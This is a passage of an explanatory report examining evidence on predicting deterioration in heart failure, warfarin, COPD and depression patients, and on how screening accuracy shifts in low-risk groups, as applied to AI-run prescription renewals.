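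### Whether acting on alerts helps

An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it and the action works. *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases* describes an encouraging early trial, MANAGE-HF, in which clinicians received HeartLogic alerts for 200 patients. The median level of one natriuretic peptide fell from 1,316 to 743 over 12 months. However, the trial compared patients with their own levels when they joined, and many had recently been in hospital or needed urgent care. People who join a study after a bad spell tend to improve anyway.

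ALLEVIATE-HF, which reported in May 2026, was a stronger test. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026), researchers at 52 American sites implanted a small heart monitor, different from HeartLogic, under the skin of 711 patients, most of whom had recently needed treatment for worsening heart failure. The researchers randomly assigned 357 patients to an intervention group. When the monitor signalled high risk, a central team of nurses could tell the patient to take extra diuretics, which remove fluid, for four days. The other 354 patients received standard care.

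The treatment was safe, with three related serious adverse events in 931 courses, but it did not help. The researchers compared pairs of patients, one from each group, first on cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events, then on symptoms and walking distance. The ratio of wins to losses for the intervention group was 0.79, and a ratio below 1 favours standard care. Adjusting for a difference in symptoms at the start raised the ratio to 1.02, which suggests no effect. Deaths and heart failure events were somewhat more common in the intervention group.

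Only 31 percent of the monitor's first alerts led to treatment with extra diuretics within 14 days. In the intervention group, 80 deaths or heart failure events followed an alert, and in 83 percent of those cases the patient had not received the treatment within 14 days. The most common reasons for not giving it were a recent change in heart failure medication and other medical conditions that complicated the decision.

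The trial in effect had its own stability rule, because patients could adjust their own treatment only when their situation was simple enough. Many of those who later had an event did not qualify in time. A looser rule might have prevented some of those events or caused more side effects. The cardiologists Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer concluded in an editorial that "alerts are not treatment" and that future trials should measure how quickly clinicians respond.

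The same problem would arise in Utah if an AI correctly escalated a heart failure patient's case and the message then waited in a queue. An AI company that reports only how many dangerous cases its system flagged would leave out what happened after the flags, which is where the process failed most visibly in ALLEVIATE-HF.

HeartLogic could still prove more useful. *Remote patient care of patients with heart failure* (2026) describes the Danish trial DANLOGIC-HF as the first randomised trial designed to test whether HeartLogic-guided care reduces heart failure events. BiotechHunter's *Danish Pragmatic Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Effect of HeartLogic-Guided Management* lists a target of 1,428 patients and an expected completion date of December 2027 for the main data.

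### Whether stable warfarin patients stay stable

Warfarin allows an unusually direct test of a stability rule because patients taking it have regular blood tests that measure how slowly their blood clots, reported as a number called the international normalised ratio (INR). The target is between 2 and 3 for most people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. The risk of a clot rises below that range, and the risk of bleeding rises above it.

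In a 2016 JAMA study, Sean Pokorney and colleagues at Duke University followed more than 3,700 such patients. They called patients stable if at least 80 percent of their INR results over six months were in range. 968 patients, or 26 percent, met this standard (Healio, 2016). Only 34 percent of them met it again in the following year (95 percent confidence interval 31 to 37 percent).

A perfect record was only slightly better at predicting stability. Of the 376 patients whose results had all been in range, 37 percent were stable the next year, compared with about 32 percent (calculated from the published figures) of those who had met the standard with a less than perfect record. The Hospitalist reports that a third of the patients with perfect records had at least one result well out of range during the next year. A rule for warfarin that required six perfect months would have excluded 90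 percent of patients and still admitted many whose results later went out of range.

The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Most long-term warfarin patients won't retain stable blood levels* raises two objections. The researchers did not record each patient's target INR, so they may have counted some acceptable results as out of range. And clinics usually call a patient stable when the INR is in range more than 65 percent of the time, which is easier to achieve than 80 percent.

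Chance also matters, because a patient has only a few tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's monthly test always has a 75 percent chance of being in range. The patient needs at least 10 of 12 tests in range to meet the 80 percent standard over a year, and has only a 39 percent chance of doing so. This patient would probably count as unstable even though nothing about them had changed. The study shows that a good six months is a poor guide to the next year's test results, but it doesn't show that two thirds of the patients got worse.

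The lost stability did not necessarily harm anyone. *Warfarin dose assessment every 4 weeks versus every 12 weeks* (Schulman, Parpia and colleagues, 2011) tested lighter supervision on 250 people in Hamilton, Ontario, whose warfarin dose had not changed for at least six months. Everyone had a blood test every four weeks. For half of them, the clinic saw the true result only every 12 weeks and received fake in-range results for the two tests in between.

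After a year, patients in the 12-week group had spent 71.6 percent of the time in range, compared with 74.1 percent in the four-week group. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of up to 7.5 percentage points, and the upper confidence bound was 7.3, so the longer interval narrowly met their criterion. Clinicians changed the dose for 37 percent of patients in the 12-week group and 56 percent in the four-week group, while bleeding, clots and deaths did not differ between the groups. Many of the extra dose changes were probably reactions to fluctuations that would have settled on their own.

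This is good evidence that stable warfarin patients don't need someone to act on every result. It is weaker evidence for leaving them unmonitored, because laboratories still tested everyone every four weeks. According to NEJM Clinician, the clinic received the true result whenever it was below 1.5 or above 4.5, so the patients in the most danger still got help. All the patients also spoke to clinic staff every four weeks. In addition, a trial of 250 people is too small to detect a modest rise in major bleeding.

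Pokorney and colleagues' results are compatible with this trial's. Past stability predicted future test results poorly, yet loosening supervision seemed to do no harm while a backup test could still catch extreme values. An AI that managed warfarin this way could use a fairly lenient stability rule. Apixaban and rivaroxaban, the newer blood thinners that Doctronic can renew, don't need INR tests, which makes them more convenient but also means that no regular test result will reveal a problem between visits.

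### Flare-ups in lung disease

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a lasting narrowing of the airways, usually caused by smoking. People with it have flare-ups that make breathing much harder and may require steroids, antibiotics or a hospital stay. I.M. Matters' *Exacerbation-susceptible subtype may exist in COPD* (2010) reports that the best single predictor of a flare-up in a large study called ECLIPSE was a treated flare-up in the previous year, which raised the odds by a factor of 4.3. That effect is much stronger than the effect of a past hospital stay in PARADIGM-HF, and it supports stability rules.

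But Donaldson, Müllerova and colleagues (2013), in *Factors associated with change in exacerbation frequency in COPD*, also found that individuals in ECLIPSE often changed from year to year:

| Flare-ups in year 1 | Patients | Average in year 1 | Average in year 2 | Two or more in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,289 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 17 percent |
| 2 or more | 543 | 3.10 | 2.30 | 61 percent |

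The patients with few flare-ups in year 1 still did much better than the others in year 2, but their average number of flare-ups doubled. They also made up 221 (40 percent) of the 554 patients who had two or more flare-ups in year 2. The average for all patients was 1.17 in both years, so the disease had not become more active overall, and some of the patients in the first row had been lucky in year 1.

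If an AI pilot enrolls patients after a calm year, their rate of problems should therefore rise afterwards, even if the AI makes no mistakes. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly suggest that the AI caused the rise. The calm year's rate would also underestimate these patients' risk.

Donaldson and colleagues looked for a measurement that would warn doctors when a patient was about to start having frequent flare-ups. Among patients who went on to have them, the amount of air they could blow out in one second had fallen by an average of 46 millilitres over the previous year, while among the others it had risen by 14. But individual changes varied by around 200 millilitres, so the measurement was useless for picking out particular patients. None of the other measurements worked well either.

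A second study, SPIROMICS, included people with milder disease. Han, Quibrera and colleagues (2017), in *Frequency of Exacerbations in COPD*, followed 1,105 of its participants for three years. Just over half had no flare-ups, 41 percent had some years with flare-ups and some without, and only 2 percent had two or more every year. Of the 839 people who had a clean year before the study, with no flare-ups, 60 percent stayed free of them for all three years, compared with 25 percent of the other 266. Two in five people with a clean year therefore still had a flare-up during the study.

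A bad record also goes out of date. *Stability of the frequent COPD exacerbator in the general population* (Reilev, Lykkegaard and colleagues, 2017) used Danish registers to follow 19,752 people who had a flare-up in 2003. About half of those with frequent flare-ups in one year did not have frequent flare-ups the next. A rule that excluded these patients for longer than a year would turn away many whose flare-ups were no longer frequent.

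The Danish figures also include deaths. Of the people still alive at the start of 2005, 59 percent had had no flare-ups in 2004. During 2005, 8.9 percent of this group died, compared with 15.8 percent of the rest, but the group still accounted for 44 percent of the deaths. The study's registers did not give causes of death, and in an elderly group many people will have died of something other than COPD.

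The conditions differ in whether a stability rule or a fresh measurement would do more to limit harm:

| Condition | How well past stability predicts | Usual speed of worsening | Measurable sign beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, fluid build-up | Moderately: hazard 46 percent higher after a hospital stay in the past three months | Days to weeks | Often: HeartLogic detected 70 percent of events, with a median warning of 34 days |
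| Heart failure, sudden death | Probably poorly: total deaths were 17 percent with no earlier hospital stay and 19 percent after a recent one | Seconds to minutes | Often none: no reported symptoms in 62 percent of cardiac arrests in one study |
| Warfarin, INR out of range | Poorly: 34 percent of stable patients met the standard again the next year | Days to weeks | Yes, if the patient has a blood test |
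| COPD, flare-ups | Fairly well for groups, less well for individuals: odds 4.3 times higher after a flare-up in the past year | Usually days | None found that reliably predicts a worse year |

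## Whether sudden changes give warning

Heart failure patients often have weeks of warning before fluid build-up puts them in hospital, but may have none before a cardiac arrest. Researchers who study abrupt change in ecosystems and the climate have a theory of why only some collapses give warning. Over the past decade, psychologists have tried to use it to predict relapses of depression and mania. If the theory is right, better data on stable patients could help predict some sudden transitions in time, but others would be unpredictable whatever data were collected.

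### Three ways out of a valley

A patient's condition is like a ball in a valley. The valley floor is the patient's usual state, and the ball's position is their state today. Bad nights and arguments push the ball up the side, and it rolls back. A second valley, beyond a ridge, represents illness.

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can leave a stable state. If the system is a ball resting in a valley, the valley can slowly flatten until a small push sends the ball over the ridge. A large push, or a run of smaller ones in the same direction, can also knock the ball out while the valley keeps its shape. Or the valley can move faster than the ball can follow.

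In the least intuitive of these cases, the valley moves sideways at a steady speed r. The ball rolls towards the valley floor at a speed of k times its distance from the floor, so it ends up trailing the floor by r/k. If r/k is greater than the distance from the floor to the ridge, the ball gets left behind, even though the valley is as deep as ever. In a simple climate model, Ashwin and colleagues found that the temperature recovered from a change in conditions at one speed, but not when the same change happened about 6 percent faster.

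Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, give psychiatric examples. Tapering off an antidepressant might gradually flatten the valley, while the death of a loved one is a large push on the ball. Stopping the drug overnight may flatten the valley too abruptly for anyone to observe the change. A person can also slide into illness without any instability, as when the valley moves slowly and carries the ball with it.

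Fried, Proppert and Rieble (2023) write in *Building an Early Warning System for Depression* that there is little data on whether people become depressed suddenly or gradually over weeks, or whether this varies from person to person.

### What a flattening valley looks like in data

In a flatter valley, the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. This is called critical slowing down, and it should raise two statistics. Variance, the average squared distance of the measurements from their mean, rises because each push carries the ball further. Autocorrelation, the correlation between one measurement and the next, rises because a ball that returns slowly will be close to where it was at the previous measurement.

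A standard model shows how large the effects are. Let X be the distance from the usual state, α the rate of recovery and σ the strength of the random pushes, so that dX = −αX dt + σ dB, where dB is random noise. The variance of X is then σ²/(2α), and the correlation between two measurements taken t days apart is e^(−αt). If the pushes stay the same and only the recovery rate falls, the results are:

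| Recovery rate per day (α) | Time to recover halfway | Variance, relative to the first row | Correlation from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 days | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 2 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 days | 10 | 0.90 |

The patient's average mood is the same in all three rows. This attracted psychologists to the idea because they could, in principle, use the statistics to detect a coming relapse before the patient felt any worse on average, and without knowing its cause.

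But the statistics change only because α falls. If a shock knocks the ball out, or the valley moves too fast, α can stay the same until the ball leaves. Ashwin and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect the usual methods to work in those cases, although they think a valley moving at a steady speed may be an exception. They call shock-driven transitions "intrinsically unpredictable".

### Why shocks can seem to give warning

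Someone reviewing the records of relapsed patients might still find rising variance and autocorrelation before relapses caused by shocks. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2013) explains why this would be misleading.

They simulated thousands of random series and picked out the few that strayed unusually far from the stable state. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions. However, the same thing happened in a model with only one valley, where no transition is possible. The rise was a sign of a large excursion, whether or not a transition followed. To get that far, the ball must have been pushed repeatedly in the same direction, and a run of such pushes raises both statistics even if the valley hasn't changed.

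Boettiger and Hastings compare this to the prosecutor's fallacy, in which a court treats a coincidence as proof of guilt because it looks only at the defendant. To avoid the same error with relapses, researchers must also check how often the pattern appears in people who stay well.

The mathematics also explains why shock-driven transitions seem to come without warning. The average wait for an excursion of size L grows in proportion to exp(L²/σ²), but the time the excursion takes grows only with log(L/σ). If L increases from 2σ to 4σ, the wait becomes about 160,000 times longer, while the excursion takes only twice as long. A patient could be stable for years and then cross the ridge in not much more time than they usually take to recover from a bad day.

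Any signal would therefore appear during the escape. Boettiger and Hastings point out that an escape that is fast for the system may still be slow enough for people to respond. For moods that normally recover within a day or so, people would probably have only a few days to respond.

### Looking for slowing down in patients

To test the theory in people, researchers ask participants to rate their feelings on a phone, often several times a day for months. They then calculate the variance and autocorrelation over a moving window of recent ratings, and check whether either rose before the participant's symptoms changed. Helmich and colleagues collected the results. The table gives those for rising autocorrelation, with ranges where the researchers tried several versions of the method:

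| Participants | Signal in people whose symptoms changed sharply | Signal in people whose symptoms did not |
|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk | 24–30 percent | 24–30 percent |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder | 25–36 percent | 16–25 percent |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 37–42 percent | 6–22 percent |
| 41 adults with depression | 44 percent | 27 percent |

The first column of results is the method's sensitivity, and the second is its false alarm rate (one minus its specificity). When they are equal, as for the young adults, a signal doesn't help predict whether someone's symptoms are about to change. The method did better for people in remission from depression, but still missed more than half of the changes. In a year-long study of 29 people with bipolar disorder, autocorrelation rose late in the run-up to manic episodes, which is slightly encouraging, but for depression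 it rose only during episodes.

These figures are probably better than a clinic would achieve. All the researchers searched for signals after data collection had ended, when they already knew whose symptoms had changed and when. A clinic would have to test each patient repeatedly as new answers arrived, and each test could raise a false alarm.

Helmich and colleagues conclude that the findings don't support using these signals to predict changes in mental health. They also cite an analysis from ecology, where the theory originated, in which signals preceded only 13 percent of transitions across 126 ecosystems. In *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals* (2022), Dablander, Pichler and colleagues also found that the signals are very sensitive to noise and depend heavily on the details of the system.

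In *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025) partly defend the theory, arguing that many studies have not tested it fairly. The theory applies only when a person starts in one stable state, which rules out rapid-cycling bipolar disorder, where moods cycle continually. Researchers must also measure the signal just before the transition, because the transition itself raises both statistics, and they should look for the signal in the same variables that change. Cui and colleagues found no clinical study that had used the same variables for both. Typically, researchers looked for signals in momentary emotions and for transitions in a separate symptom questionnaire.

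They also re-examined data from a man with depression who had answered questions up to ten times a day for 239 days. His scores on a symptom questionnaire seemed to leave a stable state, but his momentary emotions did not. If that is common, the results may be weak partly because researchers looked for warning signs in momentary emotions that had not left a stable state.

This is a reasonable case for better studies, but it doesn't help much with using the signals now. Helmich and colleagues observe that if researchers don't know what kind of transition to expect, they can explain away any failure. They could say that a missed relapse was the wrong kind of transition, or that a false alarm was a real transition nobody detected. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of the ecological research, notes that some transitions may show the opposite of the usual pattern, so researchers need to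 understand a system before choosing a signal for it. An AI that handles refills will rarely know whether a patient's next relapse would come from a gradual loss of stability or a sudden shock.

### Rising restlessness before depression

A less ambitious approach is to watch for an early symptom and raise an alarm when it gets worse. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, tried this with 41 people in remission from depression who were coming off antidepressants. Participants were asked on their phones five times a day for four months how restless they felt, and they submitted 21,180 reports.

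Smit and Snippe analysed the reports with a control chart, a tool manufacturers use to detect when a machine begins to drift. Each person's first 28 days set their baseline average and standard deviation (the typical size of day-to-day differences). After that, the chart kept a running average, updated each day as 0.9 times the previous day's value plus 0.1 times the new day's restlessness. One very bad day therefore has little effect, but slightly bad days add up over a week. The alarm goes off when the running average rises more than about 0.59 standard deviations above the baseline average.

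Depressive symptoms returned in 22 people. The chart had detected rising restlessness in 15 of them (68 percent), but it also raised an alarm in 5 of the 19 who stayed well (26 percent). In 10 of the 22, the alarm came at least a month before the symptoms returned, which would give a clinician enough time to act.

With so few people, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 84 percent, and the false alarm rate from 12 to 49 percent. But Smit and Snippe published their analysis plan in advance, after a pilot study of seven patients, so they are unlikely to have found the pattern by trying many symptoms until one worked.

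In the study, 15 of the 20 alarms were right, but more than half of the participants relapsed. If only 3 in 100 patients relapsed over the monitoring period, 30 of 1,000 patients would relapse, and the chart would flag about 20 of them. It would also flag about 255 of the 970 who stayed well, so only about 1 alarm in 13 would be right. If 11 percent relapsed, as would happen in 90 days at the ANTLER trial's rate, about 1 alarm in 4 would be right.

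Many of the false alarms result from the chart's settings. Smit and Snippe set the limit so that a person whose restlessness never really changed would have a false alarm after 318 days on average. If false alarms come at a constant rate, 26 percent of such people would have at least one in the roughly 94 days of monitoring, almost exactly the share observed. Over a full year, 68 percent would. A higher limit would make false alarms less frequent, but would also delay or prevent true alarms.

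The study also tested the chart under easier conditions than real use would. The researchers left out people with less than six weeks of data before their relapse, because the chart needs time to set a baseline, so the quickest relapses may be missing. All the participants were coming off medication, which would disqualify them from renewals by Legion's AI. It is unknown whether restlessness gives the same warning in patients who stay on their medication.

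### Allowing for bad days

Restlessness can rise for reasons unrelated to depression, such as a house move or a sick parent. In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) designed two control charts that allow for such causes. One has a separate baseline for each kind of day, so a day with an unpleasant event counts as unusual only if it is worse than the person's other days of that kind. The other uses a simple statistical model to subtract the usual effect of events and weekends.

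In simulations with one mood rating a day, the new charts detected the onset of depression up to 16 days earlier than the standard chart, and false alarms came no sooner. The advantage was greatest when events affected mood strongly and depression affected it only slightly. But false alarms did come sooner if the simulated person misreported whether something unpleasant had happened. Deciding what counts as unpleasant is harder for a real person than for a simulated one, especially if the real person's mood is already changing.

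Schreuder and colleagues also applied the charts to data from a man who relapsed after about four months. For 10 of the 12 feelings tracked, all the charts gave an alarm at about the same time. The chart with separate baselines gave an alarm for suspicion 25 days earlier than the standard one, and only that chart gave one for loneliness. Both alarms were brief, so it is unclear whether a clinician should have acted on them.

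### Who will relapse and when

Heartbeats are easier to record than feelings, because the patient doesn't have to judge anything. *Predicting recurrence of depression using cardiac complexity in individuals tapering antidepressants* (George, Kunkels and colleagues, 2023) studied people from the same project that Smit and Snippe used. Participants recorded their heartbeats for five minutes every morning and evening for four months. The researchers had usable data from 14 people whose depressive symptoms returned and 14 whose symptoms did not.

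The researchers expected the heartbeat to become less complex in the weeks before a relapse. One of their measures was entropy, which is higher when the time between beats varies less predictably. Entropy did not fall in any of the 14 people who relapsed, and the other measures showed no consistent trend.

However, average entropy over the first four weeks was clearly lower in people who later relapsed (1.60 in the mornings, compared with 1.69 in the others). So the heart recordings gave some indication of who would relapse, but not of when. Even the link between entropy and relapse is fragile, because it comes from 28 people and several measures, and those who relapsed were also ten years older on average. If it is confirmed, it would be most useful for deciding whom to admit, since one month of recordings might identify the patients likely to relapse better than a year without a hospital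 stay does.

The restlessness study had the opposite result. People who relapsed and people who didn't had about the same baseline depression scores and the same average restlessness during the first 28 days. Only the later change distinguished the two groups. A clinician who asked about restlessness only once, at the start, would have learned almost nothing about who would relapse.

A much larger project, WARN-D, may eventually clarify both questions. Fried and colleagues set out to follow about 2,000 students in the Netherlands for two years. For the first three months, the students wore a smartwatch and answered questions on their phones four times a day. After that, they completed a survey every three months. The researchers hope to find a combination of sleep, activity, mood and circumstances that predicts depression before it starts.

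Universiteit Leiden's *Machine-learning competition on forecasting depression in young adults* (2026) announced in January that data collection had finished. The team opened the data on about 1,750 participants to anyone who wanted to try predicting which of them would become depressed. The project's papers so far address narrower questions. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* used two weeks of smartwatch data to detect how depressed people currently were, and *Optimizing the frequency of ecological momentary assessments using signal processing* examined how often researchers need to ask about mood.

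A good result from WARN-D would still need retesting in patients like Legion's, because the study excluded students who were already in treatment for depression, and all of Legion's patients are in treatment. WARN-D is also better suited to finding out who becomes depressed than when. For most participants the daily data end after three months, so a depression that begins a year later will show up only in a survey.

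### Speed of detection

A control chart can also be useful without predicting anything, if it notices a transition soon after it has begun. How soon depends on how much the patient changes. With Smit and Snippe's settings, and a sudden lasting rise in the daily score, the running average would on average cross the limit after the following times:

| Rise in the daily score, in standard deviations | Days until the alarm |
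|---|---|
| 0.5 | Only if chance variation adds to the rise |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |

A delay of nine days may not matter much for depression. For psychosis, it could use up most of the time available. In Emsley and colleagues' study, patients' caregivers recalled an average of 16 days between the first signs and the relapse. Smartphone monitoring might therefore leave a clinician a week to act in a typical case, but no time when patients relapsed within days. The alarm would come even later if the signs built up gradually.

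Phones and watches can record movement, sleep and location without asking the patient anything, which could help with people who stop answering as they become ill. But Helmich and colleagues report that searching movement and heart data for slowing down had about as little success as searching self-reported mood, partly because exercise, smoking and medication also affect the measurements.

The man whose manic episode began ten days before his refill request is a more hopeful case. If he had been reporting his hours of sleep each day, and mania had cut them by two standard deviations, a chart set to detect falling sleep would have raised an alarm on about the fourth day of the episode, almost a week before he asked for sertraline. It would have done so even if an unpredictable shock had caused the mania.

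### What a look-back window throws away

A stability rule checks only whether each listed event happened to a patient during the year. Two patients might both take sertraline, with no hospital stays or dose changes. One has been equally calm all year, and the other has been getting more restless for six weeks. Smit and Snippe's chart would flag the second patient, but the rule treats both the same because it doesn't use the trend, which is where any warning in the data lies.

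The check at the time of the request does little to replace it. A question about restlessness on the day gives one reading, with no personal baseline. Even if the AI stored the answers, a patient with a 90-day supply would provide about four a year, too few for a chart and too far apart to reveal slowing recovery. In the model above, if a patient takes a week to recover halfway from a setback, the correlation between moods is 0.90 one day apart, 0.05 at 30 days, and practically zero at 90 days.

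An AI could easily collect daily answers, but it would be harder to keep patients answering and get clinicians to respond. Smit and Snippe's participants completed about 88 percent of the questionnaires, but they were motivated volunteers whom the researchers paid if they completed at least 80 percent. With the same settings, a service with 10,000 patients would have about 31 false alarms a day. If the chart worked as well as it did in the study, the service would also have four to nine correct alarms a day, depending on which of the earlier relapse rates for people on antidepressants applied. A large clinic might be able to handle that many alarms, but doing so would bring back much of the human review that the stability rule was supposed to save.

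When a shock causes the transition, even perfect daily data from before the event may contain no useful warning. More data would still help a service notice the transition sooner, if the service keeps collecting data after it sends the prescription to the pharmacy.

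## How screening accuracy changes in a low-risk group

Without daily data, an AI that handles refills can detect a recent change in a patient's health only through the check at the time of the request. A company would probably test that check on a broad mix of clinic patients, because enough of them are ill to show whether it works. In use, a rule that limits the AI to stable patients removes many visibly ill patients before the check. The check may then catch a smaller share of the patients who are getting worse, even with the same questions.

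This would be a spectrum effect, a change in a test's sensitivity or specificity when the mix of patients changes. It surprises people because doctors often learn that both figures are fixed for a given test, and that how common the disease is affects only how likely a result is to be correct.

### Urine dipsticks

According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. For example, a study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers leaves out the people who are hard to classify.

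*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) clearly showed how accuracy changes in a low-risk group, using the dipstick test for urinary tract infection. The dipstick detects nitrite from bacteria and an enzyme from white blood cells. The study included 366 adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before anyone ran the test, the clinician recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the chance of an infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then ran the dipstick and a culture, whose result was treated as the correct answer.

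The dipstick detected 92 percent of infections among the 107 patients whose estimated chance of infection was above 50 percent, and 56 percent among the other 259. The published confidence interval for the 56 percent figure is 3 to 79 percent. The 3 looks like a misprint, but the upper limit of 79 percent is still below the first group's lower limit of 82 percent.

The 259 patients resemble the cases a stability rule admits, because someone had already checked them for the usual signs and found few. A clinician who relied on a negative dipstick to send them home would have missed almost half of the infections.

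### Why tests miss mild cases

Many diseases have no sharp boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but people's true levels vary continuously and every measurement contains some error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 mmol/L, a figure invented for illustration. Someone whose true level is 9 will test above 7 about 98 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for someone at 7.5.

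A test's sensitivity is the chance that it flags a case of the disease, averaged over everyone who has the disease. If w is the share of cases at a given severity and s is the chance that the test flags a case of that severity, then sensitivity is the sum of w × s over all severities. Selecting patients changes the w's but not the s's.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated shifting a whole population towards lower values. Fewer people had the disease, and more of those who did were just over the threshold, so sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30 percent over the range they tried. At a prevalence of 20 percent, sensitivity was 85 percent in this population but 98 percent in another simulated population, where the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups. Accuracy depends on how many cases are near the threshold, and prevalence is only a rough guide to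 that.

They also give the example of a pregnancy test. It would do very well at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or there to accompany someone who is. It would do worse in the wider community, which includes women in the first days of pregnancy.

Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, found a real case in which severity differed but prevalence hardly did. They studied people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique, nearly all of whom carried the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* according to a DNA test. Pathologists examining tissue under a microscope found the bacterium in 96 percent of the infected Portuguese patients but only 66 percent of the infected Mozambicans. Among infections that both methods detected, 5 percent were mild in Portugal and 21 percent in Mozambique. The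 same pathologists read the samples from both countries, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the gap.

### The check after a stability rule

A stability rule also changes the mix of cases, because the deteriorating patients it admits tend to be less ill or to have become ill more recently. A patient on the second day of a manic episode may report only that they slept badly and feel fine, though after a month their answers may plainly call for escalation.

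Take again the invented example of 10,000 admitted requests, 100 of them dangerous, here because the patient is deteriorating, and a check with a specificity of 95 percent. Suppose now that the check had a sensitivity of 90 percent in a mixed clinic but has one of only 60 percent among these patients:

| | Expected from the clinic test | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients escalated | 90 | 60 |
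| Deteriorating patients missed | 10 | 40 |
| Safe patients escalated | 495 | 495 |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94.95 percent | 94.65 percent |

The check misses four times as many deteriorating patients as the company expected, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, so a company that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice.

Selection alone could cause a fall from 90 to 60 percent, though only if the rule is very good at finding obvious cases. Imagine that the whole clinic, before any rule, has 600 deteriorating patients. In 500 the trouble is obvious, and the check flags 98 percent of them. In the other 100 it is subtle, and the check flags half. Overall sensitivity is then 90 percent. If the rule excludes some of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, the results are:

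| Obvious cases the rule excludes | Deteriorating patients admitted | Deteriorating patients missed | Sensitivity among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 60 | 90 percent |
| 50 percent | 350 | 55 | 84 percent |
| 80 percent | 200 | 52 | 74 percent |
| 95 percent | 125 | About 50 | 60 percent |

Sensitivity falls by a third from the first row to the last, even though the check works as well as before for each patient and misses slightly fewer patients overall. Sensitivity falls because the rule has mostly removed patients whom the check would have caught.

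The danger is underestimating how many patients the check will miss. Someone who knows that the rule misses 125 deteriorating patients, and that the check catches 90 percent of such patients in a clinic, would expect the check to miss about 12 of them, but it actually misses about 50. Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the rule and the check fail independently. If both look for the same signs, they tend to overlook the same people.

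Poor records can therefore make a check look good. If the records omit most hospital stays, the rule will let many obvious cases through, and the check will catch nearly all of them. If the company then obtained better records, the check's measured sensitivity would drop even as the service became a little safer. So a company should measure how well each safeguard performs and also count the deteriorating patients who get past both.

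The second table also suggests that better detection of obvious cases would barely improve the check, because so few remain. It would help more to ask about changes that records don't show, such as sleep over the past week. Even these questions can fail when patients conceal the answer, as some do with suicidal thoughts.

### Spectrum effects and spectrum bias

A change in sensitivity doesn't always change what a test result means, because specificity may change too. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratios also change. A likelihood ratio is how much a test result multiplies the odds of disease. It is sensitivity/(1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity)/specificity for a negative one.

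Elie and Coste applied this distinction to cervical smear tests in 1,781 French women. Some had come for routine screening, while others were at referral clinics because an earlier smear had been abnormal. All of them had a direct examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked wrong, which showed who really had cancer or precancerous changes:

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
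|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Women with disease | 70 (5 percent) | 285 (62 percent) |
| Sensitivity | 70 percent | 93 percent |
| Specificity | 94 percent | 60 percent |
| Likelihood ratio, positive result | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Likelihood ratio, negative result | 0.32 | 0.12 |

A negative smear cut the odds of disease to about a third of their pre-test value in screening and about an eighth in the referral clinics, so the difference between settings was a spectrum bias. After Elie and Coste adjusted for other factors, a woman's age still affected sensitivity and specificity but no longer affected the likelihood ratios. This is a spectrum effect without bias, so a doctor can use the same likelihood ratios for younger and older women.

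Some of the difference between screening and referral came from the people who read the smears, who ordinarily knew where a sample came from and why. When other pathologists read the same smears without that information, sensitivity was 75 percent in screening and 89 percent in the referral clinics, and the setting was no longer an independent source of bias. Readers who expect disease seem to report it more often, both correctly and incorrectly. An AI that is told a patient has passed a stability rule could similarly treat a vague answer as more reassuring. A company could test for this by giving the AI the same conversation with and without the patient's record.

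When a check is used to clear patients for renewal, a large loss of sensitivity always causes bias. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for a negative result rises from 0.11 to 0.42. Even if specificity improved from 95 to 100 percent, the ratio would still be 0.40. Passing the check would lower a patient's odds of deteriorating by a little more than half, instead of by nearly nine tenths.

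But the smear tests also show why a weaker test can be good enough in a low-risk group. By the figures in the table, the smear missed about 21 women with disease in screening and about 20 in the referral clinics. The missed cases made up 1.8 percent of women with a negative result in screening and 16 percent in the referral clinics. A negative result was less informative in screening, but the women who received one were much less likely to have the disease because so few women in that group had it.

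### Ruling out a clot in the lung

The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria, or PERC, are a clinical rule similar to a stability rule. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs, and it can be fatal. If an emergency doctor already thinks an embolism is unlikely and the patient meets all eight criteria, the doctor can stop investigating without a blood test or scan. The patient must be under 50, have a pulse below 100 and blood oxygen above 94 percent, and have no one-sided leg swelling, coughing up of blood, recent surgery or injury, earlier clot, or oestrogen use.

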